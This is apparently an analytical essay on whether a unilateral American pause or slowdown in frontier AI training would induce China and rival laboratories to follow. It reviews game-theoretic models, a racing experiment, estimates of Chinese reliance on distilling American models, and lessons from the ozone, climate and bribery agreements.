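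Under full cooperation, each country would supply 4.8 and gain 57.6. Before the first country moved, both would have accepted this, because each would otherwise gain only 56. Afterwards, the second country gains 63 without an agreement, so it is better off not signing. To get it to sign, the first country would have to offer something extra or threaten to withdraw its effort.

Under Gan's original payoffs, the leader's restraint also makes the follower less willing to pause. Pausing lowers the follower's payoff by 0.4 if the leader races (from 1.0 to 0.6) and by 0.7 if the leader pauses (from 3.2 to 2.5). The effect reverses when racing alone carries a 36% risk. Pausing then lowers the follower's payoff by 0.56 if the leader races, but raises it by 0.1 if the leader pauses.

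Geoffrey Heal, an economist, and Howard Kunreuther, who studies decisions about risk, developed the more hopeful case, using airline security as one example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't, so screening is worth more to each airline when the others screen too. In such cases, investment by a few participants can be enough to "tip" the rest, making it worthwhile for them to follow without any treaty or penalty.

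Dangerous AI training could work like this. The earlier example had two programmes, each with an independent 50% chance of disaster. Suppose there are now five, each in a different country that would lose 20 in a disaster and 3 by stopping. The first country to stop raises the world's chance of survival from about 3% to 6%, which is worth only 0.6 to that country. The benefit is 1.25 for the second country to stop and 2.5 for the third, still less than the 3 each would lose by stopping, but it rises to 5 for the fourth and 10 for the fifth. If three countries stop together, the other two therefore have good reason to follow, and none of the five would then want to restart.

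The value of winning can keep the last country in this chain from stopping. When four countries have stopped, the fifth gains 10 and loses 3 by stopping. If it expects more than 7 from being the only country still racing, it will carry on, even though its programme is now the only remaining source of danger. Airlines don't face this temptation, because an airline gains nothing by being the last to screen its bags. With the United States and China as the only serious contenders, once one stops, the other is already the last country racing, so the whole question is whether it would stop too.

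### Models of competing laboratories

Two economic models from late 2026 describe competing companies instead of countries. They allow gradual changes in speed, which is closer to pacing than a choice between pausing and racing is.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

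The outcome depends on the size of that risk. When the risk is low, the firms race, because either can do better by racing than by staying at the threshold. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At levels in between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the firms may end up doing either.

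In the pacing equilibrium, the follower answers the leader's restraint with restraint only after catching up. Until then, the follower races while the leader slows to the speed of the safety threshold, or stops if it is already above the threshold. Once they are level, both pace. Someone watching only the first stage would conclude that the follower was exploiting the leader's restraint.

Whether a leader gains by slowing first depends on what the follower does after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader begins at the safety threshold and the follower a little behind. If the follower will never stop racing, the leader races too, because it earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow by racing from the start and 0.3396 by slowing until the follower is level and then speeding up again. Slowing would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5%, but would bring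 no lasting gain in safety. If the follower will pace once it is level, the leader does better by slowing. The leader also won't slow if safety is too far behind, because waiting would take too long.

In this equilibrium, the leader gets lasting restraint by giving up its lead. A follower playing this strategy would keep racing as long as it was behind, so a slowdown designed to preserve the lead, like Amodei's, would never reach the stage where both pace.

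Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much rivals slow down when one laboratory does. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster work improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but adds to a catastrophe risk that all of them share. For a small slowdown by one of N evenly matched laboratories, the others slow down too if

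prize / value of the rest of the business > N(N − 2),

and they speed up if the ratio is smaller.

When one laboratory falls behind, its rivals become likelier to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with three or more laboratories, each rival's odds of winning also move closer to even, where a little extra speed makes more difference. For caution to outweigh this incentive to speed up, the prize must be worth more than three times the rest of the business with three laboratories, and more than eight times with four.

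With two laboratories, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so any prize leads the rival to slow. This would be encouraging for two evenly matched countries, but the United States and China are not evenly matched, and the condition covers only small changes from an even start.

Rivals only partly match larger changes. In Gan's example with three laboratories, each starts by spending half its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. One laboratory then cuts its share almost to nothing (0.06%). The other two go from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule bound all three to the same low share, the risk would fall to 6%. Acting alone achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

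These models are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China, and Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the laboratory model. A company that falls behind loses profits, while a country that falls behind may fear military coercion, which makes restraint harder. But the companies in these models count only their own losses in a disaster, so a government that also cares about its citizens' lives has more reason to be careful.

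### An experimental race

Modellers assume that players work out their best replies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race for money. Participants played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

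The winner of the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people who liked risk were no more likely to choose unsafe development. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. In the most detailed analysis, if a player had been safe in the previous round and was in an average position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after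 a safe one. In the type of analysis registered beforehand, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Each choice also depended on everything earlier in the race, so none of these patterns proves cause and effect.

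The experiment gives modest support to the idea that people answer restraint with restraint, even in a game where the unsafe choice always pays more in the current round. It gives less support to the idea that greater danger makes them do so. Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed a simplified version of the race with four possible strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium strategy was to begin safely and then copy the opponent, while at 60% the equilibrium strategies all began with an unsafe move. The real players did not change their behaviour in this way between the two risk levels.

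The players also faced no shared danger, since an opponent's unsafe choice could cost a participant the prize but could not cause a disaster for both. The experiment therefore does not test the fear that leads a follower to match a pause in Gan's game, which is that its own racing will destroy what it already has.

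## How far would foreign AI progress continue without the leader?

How much an American slowdown would also slow China depends on how much China borrows from American work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question for pacing is how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. An American slowdown would reduce much of the derived part and leave the homegrown part unaffected.

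### What the follower gets from the leader

The channel that attracts most attention is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that developers at the frontier have no better model to imitate, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. A follower can save a lot of computation by skipping much of this and training on the leader's answers instead. In one study, a small model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. Both models came from DeepSeek, so the study shows that distillation works but not how much China gains from American models.

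Chinese companies seem to use it on a large scale. Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 covered about 16 million exchanges with its models, and its September report covered more than 180 million from five Chinese firms in five months. Anthropic is an interested party because it campaigns for tighter chip controls on China, but it is also one of the few organisations able to see this traffic.

Developers that use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, still need chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that how well distillation works depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training. But the copier needs less compute than it otherwise would, because American data centres generate the training data. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has improved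 its model this way, others can distil from that model.

Open weights help with that second step. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can run and modify the model. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a view in the industry that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and the other Chinese labs close the rest of the gap through post-training.

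ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. It covers distillation and several other channels:

- Researchers read about promising techniques in published work, or hear about them informally.
- Datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning often sell for far less a few months after the leading laboratories first buy them.
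- Spies can steal research secrets or the weights themselves, and staff who return home bring knowledge with them.

The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet keep out a major state's hackers, so if the United States races to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterward. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when the lead matters most.

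Chinese laboratories also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with it. Unlike distillation, these chips would be just as useful if American laboratories stopped training.

### How much of China's progress is borrowed?

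A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis estimates that China is 6–7 months behind the United States and would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't benefit from following the leader. The 6–7 month estimate rests largely on data from Epoch AI, a research group that compares models on a combined index of benchmarks and finds an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

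The larger figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP starts with the American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute, which by past trends should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, using what evidence there is, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments. ChinaTalk thinks drafting is worth slightly more than this, because distillation is only part of it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though the article starts from a smaller gap of three to six months.

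These estimates depend heavily on how compute is converted into time. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's 13 months implies a little over three months per doubling. At that rate, Parrack's nine-to-one ratio would give a lead of only about 10 months. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. If copying explains the whole difference between the lead predicted from compute and the 6.5-month lead, it could shorten the lead by anything from about four months to well over a year.

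Estimates of the gap also differ. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap for leading Chinese open-weight models had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to nine months.

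The crackdown could make all of these figures outdated. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk copying. Anthropic says early evidence points to a 90–99% cut in the data distillers collect, but it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign intermediaries. It also notes that customers can still see a coding model's actions when its reasoning is hidden, and Chinese companies can test the resulting code and train on it. If the companies do stop the copying, China should fall further behind, but a later American slowdown would also slow China less, because China's progress would depend less on American models.

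### What Chinese laboratories do for themselves

Chinese research would not necessarily stop if American research did. According to the Hindustan Times, more than half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, are of Chinese origin. 80,000 Hours adds that more and more of them stay in China to work, and credits DeepSeek with getting unusually good results from few chips. American laboratories have also adopted several techniques that Chinese laboratories pioneered, according to mtslive.

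Kyle Chan told the House committee on competition with China in written testimony that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, suggests how to reconcile this with the large estimates of copying. Chinese companies build strong base models themselves, and distillation shortens the expensive final stage of bringing those models near the frontier. Distillation can therefore contribute little to a model's total ability but still account for much of its closeness to the leader.

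Dependence also varies by company. Interconnected argues that independent laboratories copy most because they lack data, while laboratories inside large technology groups can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups copying. Anthropic has since attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, so access to data evidently doesn't remove the incentive to copy.

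Epoch AI thinks clever research probably couldn't make up for the shortage of chips. Even a company that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Epoch also observes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so borrowed ideas haven't replaced their own work. This is evidence that catching up isn't easy, but equally that these companies have research programmes that would continue without an American lead to follow.

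### Restricting inputs or delaying releases

In the first of two kinds of American slowdown that ChinaTalk considers, the government restricts what companies can use to build better models, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability requires a multiple of the compute used for the previous one, so a country that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its lead.

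On IFP's figures, halving the compute of American laboratories would shorten the 13-month American lead by about three months. But the AI Futures Project proposes leaving only 5% of compute for capability research. If companies now devote half their compute to that research, the proposal would cut it tenfold and reduce the American advantage in research compute from 16-fold to 1.6-fold. That advantage would give a lead of only about two months, assuming that Chinese companies keep devoting the same share of their compute to research. ChinaTalk's reassuring conclusion therefore depends on the restriction being moderate.

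In the other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer to test them. Suppose drafting is worth six months to China and American companies delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese companies would then get new models to learn from about six months later, so the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones may hardly change and might even grow. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities inside American laboratories grow as fast as ever. The delay wouldn't prevent accidents with unreleased models or protect them from theft.

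### How a six-month lead becomes twelve

Gan, in the paper that also contains the pause-or-race game, models what happens when the leader stops completely. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G:

monthly progress of the follower = a + δG.

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this rate. As it shrinks, there is less left to learn from the leader, so diffusion slows down and the last part of the gap takes longest. Starting from a gap G₀, the follower draws level after

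T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt.

For example, suppose the gap is 60 units and the follower gains 10 units a month, 8 through diffusion and 2 through its own research. At this speed it would need six months to cover 60 units, so it is six months behind. Here δ is 8/60, or 13.3%, and u is 8/2 = 4, so T* = ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

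| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 18.7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 7.6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0 |

If the follower had made all 10 units of progress itself, it would have caught up with the leader in six months. It takes 12 months because 80% of its progress depended on having a leader to follow.

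A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the example, it keeps its lead as long as it advances by at least 2 units a month, which is the speed of the follower's own research and a fifth of the leader's original speed. If it advances by only 1 unit a month, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months, unless the leader has finished by then. At 5 units a month, the follower never overtakes it, but the gap shrinks towards 22.5 units. If the leader then halted completely, the follower would catch up in only about seven months.

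Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI systems that speed up AI research. At full speed, the leader devotes half its compute to capability research, but it keeps its lead to the end if it devotes at least 0.85%. If it devotes only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low partly because a fourfold cut in research compute only halves the speed of progress in the model.

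Gan's model can't serve as independent evidence that China would need about a year to catch a halted United States, because it takes that estimate as an input. Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both from the AI Futures Project, which puts the raw lead at four to eight months. The model then calculates how much diffusion would make both figures true. The full version's answer of 81% is therefore derived from the two estimates, not measured. With the same 12 months, the simpler formula gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

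The fit also implies that China's own research is very weak, equal to what a laboratory could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. A 16-fold compute disadvantage would put that figure at about 6%, and a ninefold one at 11%. Under Gan's square-root rule, those shares correspond to research speeds of about 25% and 33% of the leader's, compared with 13% in the main calibration. Gan also reports results for more independent followers that start six months behind. At 27% of the leader's speed they catch up in about nine months, and at 42% in seven and a half. If compute is a fair guide to China's homegrown research, China would take eight or nine months to catch up after a full American halt, rather than twelve.

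### Why some domestic rules backfire

Gan also estimates the chance of a global catastrophe under different American policies while the follower races. The model covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Danger comes from both using powerful models and training stronger ones, and it grows with capability. Safety research reduces the danger at every later stage.

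| What the leader does | Chance of global catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower's programme | Chance if both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, moving research compute to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
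| Keeps its own monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 36% | 97% |

The first column of results rests on the very strong assumption that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by intervening against the other. If the follower continues its own programme to the end, the 12-month pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%.

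The pause works well in the more favourable case because it comes at the beginning. The leader builds up safety knowledge while its models are still comparatively weak, and that knowledge protects it through the dangerous later stages. The AI Futures Project's stopgap, simply having customers use the compute, achieves much less, and in Gan's simulation it also lets the follower overtake.

When Gan ignores the follower, the risk ceiling and the rule on older models reduce the danger from the leader's own programme from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. When the follower is racing, both rules make the world less safe than having no rule. They slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when its models are most capable. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so the world spends longer with two extremely capable programmes, one of which has done only half as much safety research as the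 other. The leader keeps its lead under both rules, so staying ahead of China is not enough to make a domestic rule safe.

The AI Futures Project prefers rules that start to constrain AI development late, when the danger is greater and more capable AIs can help with safety research. It criticises a fixed limit on compute for spending most of the extra time at low capability levels. If a rival is racing, however, extra time at those levels may be more valuable. The project partly anticipates this point, saying that more time at lower levels could be good if protection against theft and distillation is weak.

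The percentages deserve little weight. The 75% risk, the lead and the catch-up time are all assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk under the best unilateral pause rises from 29% to 49%. The follower also has a fixed path in these simulations, so it never slows down or spends more in response to the leader's restraint. The ranking of the policies is the useful result, though Gan warns that even this may not always hold.

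### Would the training move abroad?

Diffusion determines how fast existing foreign laboratories advance. A national limit could also fail because American companies, investors or researchers take their work elsewhere.

Chips are the main obstacle to large training runs abroad. According to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end computing. A company that left and could rent all the rest would have about a third as much as the United States has. Building more requires advanced chips, and the AI Futures Project, in an older forecast, expected SMIC, China's main chip maker, to lag for years behind Taiwan's TSMC, whose advantage rests on ASML's lithography machines. New data centres also need large supplies of electricity, which take time to arrange.

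American law can restrict the use of some chips already abroad. Chinese laboratories rent American chips from foreign cloud providers, and ChinaTalk says this access may soon end. If the United States can stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a third country, it could probably stop an American company from moving there to avoid a domestic limit. It could also apply the limit to a company's training in any country.

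How much data centre construction would move abroad depends on what the country limits. A ban on new data centres, like the one in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, gives companies a reason to build abroad even for ordinary customer services, and those data centres could later be used for training. IFP instead wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America. A limit on training alone would still let companies build at home and earn money from customers.

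That also reduces the risk that capital will leave. Under the AI Futures Project's rules, companies would have more compute for serving customers than before, at least at first. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue in a slowdown but doubts that this revenue would necessarily go to Chinese companies. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Investors could finance a laboratory in a third country, but it would need the same scarce chips.

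Researchers can move much more easily than data centres, and export law can't remove what they know. A complete halt would leave many of them without the work they want to do, and some of the Chinese researchers in America might go home, though any estimate of how many would be a guess. They would add to the progress China can make without the leader, but they would have far fewer chips to work with there. In the short run, relocation therefore looks like a smaller problem than diffusion to existing laboratories. Relocation would become a bigger problem if other countries acquired large stocks of chips that the United States couldn't control.

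### What dependence does to the prospects for an agreement

If other countries' AI progress depends on the leader's, the leader has time to negotiate after limiting its own training. The AI Futures Project thinks that rules slowing domestic AI development could gain about a year, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement. It argues that even if China does not follow suit, the United States will have gained experience running such rules.

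A year is a short time to negotiate limits that two rivals can verify, and the leader's advantage shrinks fastest at the start of a halt. In the worked example, the follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. If the United States began talks only after halting, its lead would be much smaller by the time the two sides reached the difficult questions.

Dependence on the leader may also give the follower less reason to sign an agreement. While the leader is halted, the follower moves closer to the frontier without accepting any obligation, whereas a mutual pause would keep the gap where it is. If the follower has already slowed because there is less to copy, an agreement would gain the leader less additional restraint.

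However, the follower may gain little by staying out of an agreement. Gan simulates a follower that secretly advances throughout a 36-month pause. It passes the frozen leader but then has nobody to learn from, so the leader still finishes first after restarting. Racing on would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for instance because of a military use. A Chinese government that understood its dependence on the leader might therefore see little chance of winning, but it could still prefer waiting and copying to signing.

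The spread of safety research from the leader to the follower would help both sides. In Gan's harsher case, where both programmes run to completion, a 12-month American pause leaves a 94% risk, but this falls to 47% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. The United States could therefore offer safety research in negotiations and become safer itself by sharing it, provided that the research doesn't also help China build more capable models.

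Cutting off the other kinds of diffusion would lengthen the time available. If the United States halved the rate of diffusion, the catch-up time in Gan's model would rise from 12 months to about 15. But the Hindustan Times reports that Chinese researchers already doubt whether they should rely on distillation, and a successful crackdown would give them another reason to develop their own methods. If China were six months behind but kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up six months after the United States halted. The United States would then be much less able to act alone, and China would have much more to offer in an agreement.

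## Did acting first bring agreement on ozone, climate and bribery?

No government has yet limited frontier training and waited to see what its rivals did, so the evidence must come from other fields. The United States outlawed foreign bribery in 1977, and a treaty against it followed twenty years later. The United States also banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying gases in 1978, and a treaty with binding limits on those gases followed nine years later. The European Union promised in 2007 to cut its greenhouse gas emissions whatever other countries did. Nearly every country eventually signed a climate agreement, but it lets each country choose its own target.

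### Ozone: a cheap first move

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), which compares the ozone and climate treaties.

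American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted, and in 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. The market was already moving away from CFC sprays when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nonessential ones in 1978, and consumers hardly noticed the cost.

The American ban on CFC aerosols affected chemical companies more. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts the loss to DuPont and other American producers at an estimated 20% of the global market. The collapse in demand left them with too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. European producers, whose governments had rejected a similar ban, kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

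A few other countries restricted aerosols soon afterwards, mostly less strictly, and world production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. But the European Community refused to follow. Its public was fairly indifferent, its industry warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. The case for the ban also weakened in the United States. New scientific reports lowered predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and in 1982 members of the American delegation said they wouldn't have banned aerosols if they had known this in 1977. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosol use.

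In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban. A wider ban would have cost Americans almost nothing, since they had already made the change, while Britain would have had to give up a profitable export. The talks were still deadlocked at the end of 1984. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research and to "appropriate" measures, without specifying them.

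### Why a treaty was worth so much to Washington

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. The "hole" frightened the public as predictions of gradual decline had not, and it revived the prospect of much wider American controls.

The EPA estimated what such controls would be worth to the United States. The economist Scott Barrett later reported the figures, and Sunstein reproduces them. They are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover the cuts eventually agreed at Montreal, which went far beyond the aerosol ban.

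| | No controls | United States acts alone | Countries act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits to the United States of acting alone would have been about 65 times the costs. In the earlier notation, Δp × L was so much larger than C that free-riding could not have prevented a first move. The exact figures are doubtful because the estimates count skin cancers up to 2165 and give a lot of weight to people not yet born, but even a large error would not change the conclusion.

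The bottom row shows why the United States still wanted a treaty. Other countries' emissions were growing, and by 2100 American cuts alone would have saved almost no ozone. Sunstein concludes that this was never a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and several other countries gained from cutting their emissions regardless of what others did. Many of them cut early, and by more than the treaty required. Ozone is therefore a poor test of whether a costly first move brings others into an agreement.

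The calculation also mattered inside the Reagan administration, where the Interior Department and the budget office opposed a strong treaty. Records published in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut at about 100 times the cost. It thought these steps would prevent about 990,000 American deaths. Reagan sided with the State Department and EPA in June 1987.

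The same records contain another argument for a treaty. Officials expected that if the talks failed, the courts would force EPA to impose cuts on American industry alone. American companies disliked that prospect even more than an international rule.

### How regulated companies became advocates of a treaty

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre considers this mechanism the most important. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), she argues that American companies joined the call for international limits because they expected strict domestic rules anyway and didn't want foreign competitors to escape them.

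DeSombre had found the same sequence in other areas. *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre, 1995) examined 13 American laws that restrict imports from countries with weaker conservation standards. Industry and environmentalists often fought over the American standard at first. Once it was in force, companies that had to meet it wanted their foreign rivals to meet it too or lose access to the American market. Environmentalists wanted wider protection, so both groups now had a common demand.

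The 13 laws are all cases in which the alliance got legislation passed. Working out how often a domestic standard leads to pressure for a foreign one would require also counting the standards that companies put up with or got repealed. The mechanism depends, too, on a market that foreigners want to sell in.

The best-known example is DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer. In September 1986 it stated that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" and supported a limit on worldwide emissions, though it still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger.

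Some Europeans suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create customers for them. DeSombre rejects this, because DuPont stopped looking for substitutes (other than for aerosols) around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international rules had become likely. Sunstein, however, attributes industry's change of position to progress on substitutes. DuPont's statement helps reconcile the two accounts. By 1980 the company had identified several suitable compounds but had no commercial reason to develop them. If that changed, it thought it could bring them to market in about five years.

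Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, so few customers would buy them voluntarily. A worldwide rule would give customers a reason to switch. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, whereas the substitutes needed advanced chemistry and heavy investment that few competitors could afford. DuPont could therefore expect to earn more under a treaty than without one. It is hard to establish how far this drove its decision, because the company explained its behaviour differently to different audiences (Smith 1998).

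In the final negotiations the United States proposed a 95% cut and the Europeans a freeze. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 settled on a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. It gave developing countries ten extra years and restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. DuPont did not announce until March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. An environmental lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* called this a "late conversion". In 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs. By then Imperial Chemical Industries had also seen the commercial opportunity.

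Accounts of the Montreal Protocol emphasise different causes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited American leadership. Sunstein credits national self-interest, while Maxwell and Briscoe credit a combination of DuPont's interests, the ozone hole and the threat of domestic rules. The timing counts against the simplest explanation, that other countries followed the American example. In the seven years between the American aerosol ban and the discovery of the ozone hole, the ban persuaded hardly any of the major holdouts.

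The ban probably helped indirectly. It left American producers with less CFC business to defend, and it made the threat of further unilateral rules believable because the government had already imposed one. But these effects probably wouldn't have produced a treaty by 1987 without the alarming new science.

### Climate: two kinds of conditions

Climate negotiators, like those on ozone, began with a framework convention, in 1992, and planned to add binding limits later. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto meeting that was meant to set those limits, the US Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution 95 to 0. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period.

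The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits only for richer countries. President Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The European Union, Japan and others went ahead, and the protocol took effect in 2005. Their example did not lead the United States or China to accept a binding limit. China had ratified the protocol, but as a developing country it had no emission target.

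Sunstein attributes the contrast with ozone to the costs and benefits that American officials saw. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied, so reassurance about other countries' behaviour would not have been enough. The Senate's condition may have reflected a real fear of foreign competition, but it was also a convenient reason to refuse a treaty that many senators didn't want on any terms.

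The European Union made part of its climate pledge conditional to encourage other countries to act. In March 2007 its leaders promised to cut emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries did their share. Both pledges still stood at the Copenhagen summit in December 2009.

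The summit ended in a short political accord without binding targets, and the Union never moved to 30%. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that the 20% target would cost about €48 billion a year by 2020 and the 30% target about €81 billion. Poland, which relied heavily on coal, was among the members that resisted going further. Emissions in 2020 were roughly 30% below the 1990 level anyway, partly because of the pandemic.

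This result suggests why the offer had so little influence. The extra ten percentage points were worth little to the United States or China compared with the changes they would have had to make at home. The Union also hadn't said exactly what counted as "comparable", so other governments couldn't know what would trigger the higher figure. And because it had already promised 20%, it could no longer offer most of its cut in exchange for action by others.

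The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each member to submit a pledge but lets its government decide what to pledge. In January 2025, the United States notified the United Nations that it would leave the agreement for a second time (Zaelke 2026, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*). The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries carry out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under current policies. The pledges would cut global emissions by about 15% between 2019 and 2035 if fully carried out, but limiting warming to 2°C would take a cut of about 35%, and limiting it to 1.5°C about 55%.

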